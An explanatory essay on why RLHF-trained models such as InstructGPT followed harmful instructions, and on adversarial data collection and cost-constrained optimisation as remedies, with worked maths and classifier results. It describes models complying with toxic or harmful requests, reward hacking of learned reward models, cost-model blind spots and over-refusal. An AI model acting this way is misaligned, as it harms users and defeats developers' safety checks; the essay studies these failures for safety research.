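# Adversarial data collection and constrained optimisation as remedies for harmful outputs in RLHF

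## RLHF, its harmful outputs and the two proposed remedies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare the model's responses, a second model learns from their choices to predict which responses they would prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the second model scores highly. By 2023, RLHF had become the central method for fine-tuning the most capable language models, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023).

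RLHF made models much better at following instructions, including harmful ones. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a family of RLHF models that OpenAI offered to its customers. They wrote that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they followed even harmful instructions, and suggested two remedies that they had not tried. Adversarial data collection means asking people to search for inputs on which the current model behaves badly, then labelling those cases and adding them to the training data. Constrained optimisation here means maximising the predicted quality of the responses while keeping harmful behaviour within a stated limit.

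### How RLHF trains a model

A large language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in web text. This objective does not reward answers for being useful or decent. Ouyang and colleagues tried to address this in GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, using versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgement.

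Contractors first wrote demonstrations, which were good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors had made up some of the prompts, and others came from customers experimenting with early versions of the model. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model was the first version of the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

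Next came comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts a contractor ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine responses yield 36 separate judgements that one is better than another. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, its prediction of how much people would like the response. Training made the following loss as small as possible:

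$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the rejected response, $D$ the collection of comparisons and $r_\theta$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the reward model in effect predicts a 73% chance that a person would pick it, and a lead of two points corresponds to 88%. The loss is large when the model scores the rejected response well above the preferred one.

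The resulting score is fairly rough. Contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and to save money Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by one person. When they trained reward models on some contractors' comparisons and tested them on others', the models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time. The score also combines everything a contractor cared about into one number, so it does not separate usefulness from harm.

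Reinforcement learning is the last step. The policy receives one of about 31,000 customer prompts and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Apart from an extra term that preserved the model's skill at ordinary text prediction, the quantity to maximise was the average of

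$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

over the policy's own responses. The first part is the reward. The second is the KL penalty, a charge for moving the trained policy's response probabilities ($\pi^{\text{RL}}$) away from those of the starting model ($\pi^{\text{SFT}}$). KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the measure of distance that the average log ratio computes. Suppose that the starting model gives some short response a probability of one in a thousand and training raises it to one in ten. The log ratio is then about 4.6, and at InstructGPT's setting of $\beta = 0.02$ the charge comes to about 0.09 points of reward.

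The penalty exists to limit reward overoptimisation, in which a policy trained too hard on a learned reward can keep raising its score while the real quality of its behaviour falls. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an example from Atari games, in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model climbed while its score in the game collapsed. In InstructGPT, human ratings were poor with no penalty and with a penalty strength of $\beta = 2$, and were best with $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02.

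A KL penalty is only indirectly a safety measure. It penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, whatever the content of the response, so a harmful answer that the starting model would readily have given incurs no extra penalty.

### What InstructGPT did with harmful requests

RLHF worked very well by its main measure, human preference. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version's responses to those of the GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

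The models' obedience resulted from how their training data was labelled. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, helpfulness conflicted with harmlessness, and Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors labelling the training data to put helpfulness first. (For the final evaluations, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".) They prioritised helpfulness in training because the alternative required difficult design decisions that they preferred to leave for later. Whether an output does harm depends on where it ends up, and toxic text can even be useful, for instance to train a toxicity detector. The reward model could learn only what the labels contained, and the finished models followed the user's instruction in most cases, even where that could lead to real harm. One of the samples in the paper's appendix is a question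 about stealing from a grocer.

To measure toxic language, the team had each model complete 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set, and scored the completions with Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer. In one condition, the prompt also included an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language". The average scores in that condition were as follows (higher means more toxic):

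| Model size (parameters) | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.250 | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| 6 billion | 0.261 | 0.250 | 0.512 |
| 175 billion | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

When the models were instructed to be toxic, InstructGPT's toxicity score was 40% higher than GPT-3's at the largest size, nearly double at the middle size, and hardly different at the smallest. With no instruction, the largest models scored about the same (0.234 for InstructGPT, 0.231 for GPT-3). With an instruction to be polite and respectful, the largest InstructGPT model was less toxic than GPT-3 (0.196 against 0.233). So training had made the model more responsive both to instructions to be toxic and to instructions to be respectful.

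The middle column suggests that the increase came from reinforcement learning on the reward model, since models that had only imitated demonstrations were slightly less toxic than GPT-3 under the offensive instruction. The reward model may have learned to favour compliance. However, the imitation-only model's low toxicity may have another explanation. Contractors found its continuations less coherent than those of the other models, and Ouyang and colleagues thought it might be producing very short or degenerate text, which would score low on toxicity. The absolute values also run high because the team deliberately sampled many toxic openings. Human raters confirmed the results for the respectful and neutral prompts but did not rate the offensive condition, so the results for that condition rest on the automatic scorer alone.

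InstructGPT also made less harmful errors. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the 175-billion-parameter model accepted the premise and offered several theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model gave the sock answer because few training prompts contained a false premise and it generalised poorly to such prompts. This difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it later receives is called distribution shift. They suspected that the hedging came partly from their own instructions, which had told contractors to reward epistemic humility.

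Later models shared some of these weaknesses. Casper and colleagues' list of failures in deployed RLHF models up to 2023 includes invented facts, leaked private information and a continuing vulnerability to jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get round the limits a developer has trained into a model.

### The two suggestions

The InstructGPT paper discusses adversarial data collection twice, for two different purposes. The first passage concerns the errors in the socks and pumpkin examples, which are accepting a false premise and hedging too much. Ouyang and colleagues believed that both "could be dramatically reduced with adversarial data collection". The reasoning is easy to follow for false premises, because people trying to trip up the model will write many such prompts and fill the gap in coverage. It is less clear for hedging, because if the instructions had taught contractors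 to favour hedged answers, more prompts labelled under the same instructions would presumably reflect the same preference.

The later passage, in a discussion of open questions, covers toxic, biased and otherwise harmful outputs. It suggests that labellers look for the model's worst-case behaviours, which are then labelled and added to the dataset. Both passages cite a 2019 paper on dialogue safety by Dinan and colleagues.

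The proposal does not specify which of InstructGPT's three datasets should receive the adversarial prompts, and their effect depends on this. A demonstration of a good refusal teaches the policy directly. A comparison in which the refusal beats the harmful answer corrects the reward model. A prompt used for reinforcement learning has no label, so it gives the policy practice on that kind of input but helps only if the reward model already scores the responses correctly. The labelling rule matters just as much. Harmful obedience came only partly from having too few adversarial prompts, and contractors still told to put helpfulness first would label the new cases in favour of obeying. Adversarial collection can therefore fix this failure only if the definition of the better answer also changes. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they planned to explore training models to refuse some instructions.

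Constrained optimisation appears three paragraphs later, in a list of other algorithms that one might use to train a policy on the same kind of data. Such methods would maximise the reward model's score "conditioned on generating a small number of harmful behaviors". The passage cites a 2017 paper on constrained policy optimisation by Achiam and colleagues, but doesn't explain how to recognise a harmful behaviour or how small the number should be.

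The team had trouble recognising harmful outputs. Early in the project they asked contractors to mark whether an output was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They switched to narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. Most of these categories appeared too rarely in customers' prompts to show statistically significant differences between models. Limiting harmful behaviour requires some measure of harm, and ordinary traffic had supplied very few examples for building one.

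The two remedies could naturally be combined. People who search for bad behaviour would produce the examples that ordinary traffic lacks, those examples could train a separate measure of harm, and constrained optimisation could then keep that measure low. This design is sensible but is an interpretation. Ouyang and colleagues suggested the remedies separately, tested neither and did not propose combining them.

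### The same ideas in 2018

Both remedies had appeared together four years earlier, in the 2018 paper on reward modelling. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team, was its first author, and it was written mostly at DeepMind. The paper is a research agenda and has no experiments of its own on either remedy. It describes a general scheme that learns a reward function from a user's feedback, then trains an agent to maximise it. RLHF for language models is one case of this scheme. The paper lists five challenges that might stop the scheme from working on harder tasks and discusses ten approaches to them, including side-constraints and adversarial training.

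A side-constraint is a learned rule about what the agent may not do, separate from the reward. Leike and colleagues argue that blocking an action can work better than attaching a large negative reward to it, because the agent may earn the loss back. For example, if a forbidden step loses the agent 10 points but lets it earn 15 later, an agent that maximises its total will take the step. A larger penalty helps only until the agent finds, or wrongly believes it has found, a reward that outweighs it, and an exploitable flaw in the reward model could provide one.

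InstructGPT received one reward per response, after which the episode ended, so there was no later reward to collect. A similar trade-off could still occur within that single score. A response that gained 5 points for being useful and lost 3 for being harmful would score higher than a refusal worth 1. The 2022 suggestion is also milder than an outright block. Leike and colleagues mention two ways to use a learned constraint, which are stopping individual actions and enforcing a limit while the policy is being updated. For the second, they cite the same work by Achiam and colleagues that the InstructGPT paper cites. A limit of that kind allows a small amount of harmful behaviour and doesn't specify which prompts will produce it.

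Adversarial training is a known technique for making neural networks more robust by training them on inputs deliberately altered to fool them. In their 2018 paper, Leike and colleagues proposed a broader version, in which agents are trained to look for weaknesses in the reward model, opportunities to exploit it, and the smallest disturbance that leads to an unacceptable outcome. A user would then review the failures and add them to the feedback data. Leike and colleagues compared this to the work of red teams, which look for attacks that a real adversary might use. Red teaming has since become the usual name for deliberately probing a model for harmful behaviour, whether to test the model or to gather training data. In the 2018 version, programs search mainly for flaws in the reward model, whereas in the InstructGPT paper, human labellers search for bad behaviour in the language model itself.

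Leike and colleagues also set out which challenge each approach was meant to address:

| Challenge | What it means | Side-constraints | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | Enough labels may cost too much | no | no |
| Feedback distribution | The reward model must judge situations unlike its training data | no | no |
| Reward hacking | The agent gains reward through a loophole | yes | yes |
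| Unacceptable outcomes | Some results are so costly that the agent must avoid them altogether | yes | yes |
| Reward-result gap | The agent behaves badly even with a correct reward model | no | yes |

The paper does not list either remedy for feedback distribution, the challenge closest to the false-premise problem. It instead lists online feedback (collecting labels while the agent trains), natural language, uncertainty estimates and inductive bias (the built-in tendencies that shape how a model generalises). The hope that adversarial data would repair thin coverage therefore goes beyond what the paper's 2018 scheme claimed for such data.

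The two papers differ less than they appear to in the table. Leike and colleagues mention, under both unacceptable outcomes and the reward-result gap, that changes in the input distribution can disrupt the agent's behaviour. In discussing feedback distribution, they say that without a principled solution, one could widen the training data until it covers all relevant cases. Adversarial collection is one way to widen it. But they did not claim that a reward model trained on the failures people found would also be accurate on undiscovered ones.

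They acknowledged that side-constraints put an additional burden on the people giving feedback, who have to understand which actions can lead to an unacceptable outcome and may need help from other trained agents to do so. They also noted that adversarial training may need more data, and that even if it fixes the problem it "might push the data requirements beyond affordable limits". On the same difficulty, Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that feedback data should ideally resemble what a model will encounter in use, with extra weight on cases that are hard for the reward model, and they listed adversarial examples among the things that have helped. They also classed the trade-off between the cost and quality of human feedback as fundamental, meaning that no improvement within RLHF will fully remove it.

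## Why the remedies were expected to generalise

A model in use receives prompts that nobody has labelled, so neither remedy is much use unless it also works on cases that people have not examined. Ouyang and colleagues did not argue for either remedy at length, so the fuller arguments come from earlier and later work. Adversarial data would help by changing what the models learn from. A constraint would instead leave the data unchanged and apply a learned measure of harm to every response that the policy writes during training, including the many that no person reads.

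### The coverage argument

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen prompts all miss this failure is $(1 - 0.0001)^n$, so it takes about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Among the 33,000 or so prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, a failure this rare would probably have appeared only about three times, and the contractors disagreed often enough that they might have mislabelled one of the three. Collecting a hundred examples would take around a million random prompts, but a service that handles a million prompts a day would produce about a hundred such failures daily.

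People who are looking for the failure can read the model's answers, guess what makes it go wrong and reword the request, rather than sampling at random. If, for illustration, one attempt in twenty succeeds, 59 attempts give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, and about 2,000 attempts yield a hundred examples. Searching deliberately takes far fewer attempts whenever searchers hit the failure much more often than ordinary users do by accident.

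Ordinary traffic also leaves gaps. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that questions collected from a product's users reflect what those users think the product can do. Customers who tried early versions of InstructGPT would rarely have asked for things they thought it could not do. Once people learn that a newer model can do more, their requests change, and a failure rate measured on the old requests no longer applies.

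Leike and colleagues also note that feedback on ordinary behaviour concerns outcomes that have already happened, whereas preventing an unacceptable outcome requires a reward model that scores it correctly before the agent has ever produced it. They suggest that users could give feedback in anticipation of likely pitfalls. A contractor who provokes a harmful answer in a test does something close to this, since the failure happens before any customer sees it. Leike and colleagues also consider distribution shift a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes repair a policy as long as the reward model still works. That is a reason to use adversarial cases to correct the reward model (or a cost model), and not only as demonstrations for the policy to imitate.

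### From known failures to unknown ones

Adversarial data collection adds examples of failures to the dataset. It also relies on the assumption that the failures people find are similar enough to the ones they miss that training on the first group will correct both.

The one-in-10,000 failure rate could consist of ten equally common families of prompt, such as dangerous questions presented as fiction or requests split across several innocent-looking steps. If contractors found a few examples from eight of them, and the model generalised perfectly within each, the failure rate would drop to one in 50,000. More examples from the same eight families would not lower it further. The InstructGPT contractors worked mostly in English, for instance, so they might have missed a family of failures that appears only in other languages. If the same people then test the retrained model, they will probably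 miss that family again and report better results than users will get.

Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent that has learned to do a broad range of real tasks may already have picked up high-level concepts closely related to what users want. Teaching it an objective in terms of those concepts could take far less feedback than teaching it from scratch. For example, a language model that has read a lot about theft might need only a few labelled cases before it treats most requests for help with theft alike. But Leike and colleagues also note that small changes to an input that would not mislead a person can fool a neural network, which suggests that networks do not always group cases as people do. They conclude that more labelled data may not be enough and that a model may also need the right built-in tendencies to generalise from it. Both points are conjectures, and only experiments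 can settle which better describes harmful prompts.

Bowman and Dahl make the main argument that adversarial collection might narrow the data. They were writing about test sets for language understanding, which were often built by keeping only the examples that a particular model gets wrong. This can leave out skills that the task needs but the model already has, and it concentrates the dataset on a few kinds of error. They argue that "collecting examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. They also note that a new model can score higher on such a test by making different mistakes, since nobody selected examples of those mistakes.

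Only part of this criticism applies to training data. Ouyang and colleagues proposed adding adversarial cases to the existing dataset, which would keep the ordinary cases the model already handles. The narrowing remains a concern, because people who find a trick that works have good reason to reuse it, particularly if they are paid for successes. The point about different mistakes also applies, because a retrained model fails in new places, so attacks collected against the old model go out of date and the search has to start again. The added cases could also teach over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) if nearly all of them call for a refusal and few resemble legitimate requests on the same topics.

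Standard crowdsourced datasets are not especially diverse either. Bowman and Dahl say that these datasets rely heavily on repetitive, easy cases. They suggest that experts could add examples to fill gaps they notice in a test set, and that occasional adversarial competitions could accompany ordinary testing. Mixing ordinary and adversarial data seems a reasonable response to their criticism, although their paper does not test such a mixture as training data.

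### Maximising reward under a limit on harm

For language models, the separate measure of harm that a constraint needs is usually a cost model, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number that rises with harmfulness. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained theirs on people's judgements of harm alone, in such a way that harmful responses tend to score above zero and harmless ones below it. With a reward model $r$, a cost model $c$, a starting model $\pi_0$ and a limit $d$, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

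$$\max_{\pi}\; E\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d$$

where the averages run over the training prompts $x$ and the policy's own responses $y$. This is the ordinary RLHF objective with a ceiling on average cost.

Dai and colleagues started from a stricter condition, that every possible response have a cost of zero or less. They relaxed it to a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every response meets the condition. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, also describe the strict version as hard to solve with neural networks. A language model gives almost any string of words at least a tiny probability, so a rule against every harmful response would exclude nearly all policies.

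A limit on average cost is easiest to interpret when every harmful response has a cost of $+1$ and every harmless one has a cost of $-1$. If a fraction $p$ of the responses is harmful, the average cost is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so a limit of $-0.8$ allows up to 10% of responses to be harmful. But real cost models can return any number, so a limit on average cost does not determine how many responses will be harmful.

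### The Lagrangian and its optimum

The standard way to handle the limit is to bring it into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which puts a price on cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives this combined quantity, known as the Lagrangian, with the limit shown explicitly. With the KL penalty included, it is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = E\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

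To see why this works, suppose someone picks a policy and an opponent then picks $\lambda$ to minimise $L$. If the policy's average cost is above $d$, the opponent can make $L$ as low as they like by increasing $\lambda$. If the cost is below $d$, the opponent's best choice is $\lambda = 0$, which leaves the original objective. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

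In practice, it is easier to reverse the order and find the best policy for each $\lambda$ before finding the right $\lambda$. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, show that both orders give the same answer if at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare, a requirement known as Slater's condition. They also show that only one policy is optimal. Their constraint sets a minimum level of welfare for a protected group, but reversing its sign turns it into a maximum cost.

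For a fixed $\lambda$, calculus gives the best policy directly. On a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \lambda c(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big]$$

and the probabilities must add up to one. (The term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so it makes no difference here.) At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain, which means that $r - \lambda c - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ has the same value for every response. Rearranging gives

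$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big((r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. So the best policy takes the starting model's probabilities, raises them for responses with high reward and lowers them for responses with high cost.

Suppose a prompt asks for something harmful and has two possible responses, which the starting model gives with equal probability. The harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of $+1$, and the refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of $-1$. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of the harmful answer against the refusal are $e^{2 - 2\lambda}$, because the two responses differ by 2 in both reward and cost.

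With no constraint, $\lambda$ is zero and the odds are $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, so the policy gives the harmful answer with probability 0.88. A cost limit of $-0.8$ caps that probability at 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. Solving $e^{2-2\lambda} = 1/9$ gives a $\lambda$ of about 2.1.

### Finding the multiplier

The limit $d$ does not appear in the formula for the best policy. It affects the policy only by determining $\lambda$, so a developer who subtracted 2.1 times the cost from the reward, with no constraint, would get the same optimum. The practical advantage of using a constraint is in finding the right weight.

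Developers can rarely guess that weight in advance, partly because it depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. If the team retrained the reward model and all its scores doubled, the harmful answer would lead the refusal by 4 points. With the weight fixed at 2.1, the model would then give the harmful answer 45% of the time. Keeping that rate at 10% would require a weight of about 3.1, and a method that adjusts $\lambda$ to meet the limit would find that value.

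The optimum becomes more sensitive to the size of the penalty as $\beta$ shrinks. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the optimal policy in the example gives the harmful answer more than 99% of the time with a penalty of 0.95, and less than 1% of the time with a penalty of 1.05. Actual training runs would presumably stop well short of either optimum, but the two penalties would still move the policy towards very different behaviour.

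Setting the penalty very high to be safe can also make the policy refuse harmless questions more often. For example, suppose a full answer to a harmless question on a sensitive subject has a reward of 2 and a cost of $-0.5$, and a refusal again has a reward of 0 and a cost of $-1$. With $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, the policy answers 88% of the time with no penalty, 72% with a penalty of 2.1 and only 38% with a penalty of 5.

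The usual procedure for finding $\lambda$ alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is the average cost of the policy's recent responses and $\alpha$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, stopping at zero. This rule follows from the Lagrangian, because the slope of the best achievable $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $d$ minus the average cost, and the rule moves $\lambda$ downhill. Latham and Moharrami explain that this search is over a single number and the function is convex, so it has no false minimum.

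In the two-answer example, suppose that $\lambda$ starts at zero, $\alpha$ is 1 and the policy reaches its optimum after every update. The unconstrained policy has an average cost of 0.76, which is 1.56 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises to 1.56 and the harmful answer's probability falls to 0.25. The next three updates raise $\lambda$ to 1.85, 1.96 and 2.02, and it gradually approaches 2.1. Real training updates $\lambda$ before the policy reaches its optimum, so $\lambda$ can overshoot.

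*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to multimodal models, uses a different version of the rule. It updates the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$ above zero, and uses a moving average of the cost model's output to smooth out noise.

A limit, unlike a fixed penalty, also requires a meaningful zero on the cost scale. Latham and Moharrami note that comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 1 to the cost of every response to a given prompt would not change the comparisons or, for a fixed $\lambda$, the best policy. But it would raise an average cost of $-0.8$ to $+0.2$, so a policy that had met the limit would now violate it. Dai and colleagues dealt with this by also asking people whether each response was harmful or harmless, which gives the cost model a boundary to place at zero.

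### The algorithm that InstructGPT cited

The constrained method that Ouyang and colleagues cited came from robotics. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted robots to stay within safety limits throughout training, because a robot can damage itself or hurt someone while it is still learning. Multiplier updates like those above can lead to a policy that meets the limit in the end, but earlier policies may break it.

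Their algorithm recalculates the multiplier at every step. It restricts how far the policy may move, estimates how reward and cost will change within that range, and picks the step with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost under the cost limit. They proved that an exact version of this step can exceed the cost limit only by a bounded amount, which shrinks as the permitted movement shrinks. The practical version uses approximations and includes a recovery step for when the policy exceeds the limit.

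Achiam and colleagues tested constrained optimisation on simulated robots. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred costs for leaving a narrower safe area. With a fixed penalty of 1, it pursued the reward and incurred very high costs. With a fixed penalty of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward. The constrained algorithm found a workable penalty weight without manual tuning. An alternative method, which updated a penalty multiplier gradually, usually met the cost limit by the end of training but often over- or under-corrected along the way. In simpler tasks, starting that multiplier at 1,000 kept the robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

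These experiments support choosing the weight automatically. They are weak evidence about harmful text, because the experimenters defined the costs themselves and could measure exactly when a robot left the safe area. Dai and colleagues also used gradual multiplier updates, so the guarantee for each step does not apply to their method. The missing guarantee may matter less for a language model than for a robot, since a harmful response written during training does not have to reach anyone outside the laboratory.

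### When the cost model is wrong

A constraint was expected to generalise because the cost model can score responses to prompts that nobody has labelled. Reinforcement learning can then use a relatively small set of human judgements to discourage harmful answers to a very large number of prompts, but only where the cost model's scores are right.

Suppose the policy from the two-answer example trains on a new prompt with the same rewards, but the prompt's wording is unfamiliar and the cost model wrongly gives the harmful answer a cost of $-1$. Both answers now have the same cost, so the penalty cancels out and the probability of the harmful answer returns to 0.88. Raising $\lambda$ would not help, since the two penalties would still be equal.

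The error can also affect other prompts. Suppose half the training prompts are like this one and the cost model scores the other half correctly. The misjudged half appears to have a cost of $-1$ whatever the policy does, so the other half can have a higher cost without pushing the average over the limit. The multiplier settles at about 1.7 instead of 2.1, and the harmful answer's probability on the correctly scored prompts doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. The measured average cost is exactly $-0.8$, but the true average is about $+0.08$.

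Adversarial data collection can correct this kind of error. The policy answers harmfully on the misjudged prompt 88% of the time, so anyone who tries a similar prompt will see the failure quickly. Once people label the answer as harmful and the cost model learns to assign it a cost of $+1$, the original $\lambda$ of 2.1 brings the probability of a harmful answer back to 0.10. Adversarial data collection finds the cost model's errors, and constrained training then applies the correction to every similar prompt that the cost model now scores correctly. The combination still assumes that undiscovered failures resemble the ones people have found.

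A search of the policy's behaviour will not find every error in the cost model. If the cost model rates a harmless answer as harmful, the policy refuses, and people looking for harmful outputs have no reason to report the refusal. Finding those errors requires contributors who look for unnecessary refusals.

### How safe prompts can offset unsafe ones

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on average cost lets harmless answers to some prompts offset harmful answers to others. Suppose a policy gives harmless answers to nine prompts, each with a cost of $-1$, but always gives a harmful answer to a tenth prompt, with a cost of $+1$. The average cost is $-0.8$, so the policy meets the limit.

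If nine of ten prompts have a cost of $-1$ whatever the policy does, and the tenth is the prompt from the worked example, the constraint has no effect. The unconstrained policy gives the harmful answer to the tenth prompt with probability 0.88, but its average cost over all ten is about $-0.82$. This is already below the limit, so $\lambda$ stays at zero.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for cases where responses scored as extremely safe offset unsafe ones in the average cost. In their example, the cost model gives one response a cost of $-10$ and another a cost of 5, so the average is $-2.5$ even though half the responses are unsafe.

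The problem also appeared in training. One model's average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its responses had costs above zero. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer, but training that penalised unsafe responses without letting safe ones offset them reduced the number of unsafe responses. The experiment used the cost model's scores to decide which responses were unsafe, so it would not reveal harm that the cost model had missed. But it shows that the problem occurs with real models, and it has led several groups to replace the average constraint with stricter ones.

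A simpler response is to change the mix of training prompts. If a share $s$ of them invites a harmful answer, and all the others cost $-1$, the average cost is $-1 + 2sp$, where $p$ is the probability of a harmful answer to the prompts that invite one. A limit of $-0.8$ therefore requires $p$ to be no more than $0.1/s$. Using the rewards and costs from the worked example, the same limit has the following effects:

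| Share of prompts inviting harm | Multiplier $\lambda$ | Probability of a harmful answer to those prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 2.1 | 0.10 |

So adding adversarial prompts tightens the constraint even though the limit stays the same. A developer could do the same by keeping the share at 10% and lowering the limit to $-0.98$, but this would be harder to enforce accurately. Only ten responses in a batch of 100 would come from prompts that invite harm, and the limit would allow one harmful answer per batch, so a policy that gave twice as many as allowed would differ by only one answer. A larger share of adversarial prompts gives a more reliable measurement and more training on the cases that matter. It also raises $\lambda$ for every prompt, including harmless questions on sensitive subjects, so it can increase over-refusal.

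Because the mix of prompts matters so much, a reported limit means little unless the developer also describes that mix. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee covers only an average over a fixed distribution of prompts, not individual prompts, individual responses or distribution shift. In the idealised formula, a multiplier found on a heavily adversarial mix would protect ordinary users too, since the probabilities for each prompt depend only on $\lambda$ and the scores for that prompt. A trained network only approximates the formula, and may do so poorly on prompts unlike those it trained on. Most of these methods also stop using the cost model once training ends. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes an exception, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model writes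 its response.

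## Controlled comparisons of adversarial and ordinary data collection

To test whether adversarial data collection works, researchers must compare it with standard data collection while keeping the task, the amount of data and the starting model the same. Four groups ran experiments of roughly this kind between 2019 and 2022. Their models were classifiers and question-answering systems, much smaller than current language models, and none of the experiments used RLHF. The results are outdated as measures of what models can do, but they are still unusually clean evidence about data collection because the experimenters changed little else.

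Some of the classifiers also performed much the same task as a cost model, so their results are reasonable evidence of what a cost model might learn from adversarial data. The results are weaker evidence of how a policy trained against that cost model would behave, because the policy can exploit the cost model's remaining errors.

Training on adversarial data can bring two benefits. The first is robustness to similar attacks, which means that the model does better on new inputs written in the same way as its adversarial training data. The second is wider generalisation, which means that it also does better on other kinds of input, such as those from ordinary users, on unfamiliar subjects or from attackers using other methods. The coverage argument depends on at least some wider generalisation.

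### Robustness to similar attacks

For adversarial data collection, the InstructGPT paper cites an experiment on detecting offensive messages. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, started with a classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The task was a simple game in which workers saw how the classifier labelled their messages and had two tries to score each point. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the team retrained the classifier on them and asked workers to beat both the new version and the original. They did this for three rounds.

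For comparison, the team collected another 3,000 offensive messages by asking for them, with no classifier to beat. They mixed each collection with nine times as many harmless messages, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained classifiers on the rest together with the Wikipedia comments.

They reported F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged messages that were offensive) and recall (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flagged). A perfect classifier scores 100.

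| Test messages | Original classifier | Standard data, 3 rounds | Adversarial data, 1 round | Adversarial data, 2 rounds | Adversarial data, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| Adversarial, all rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |
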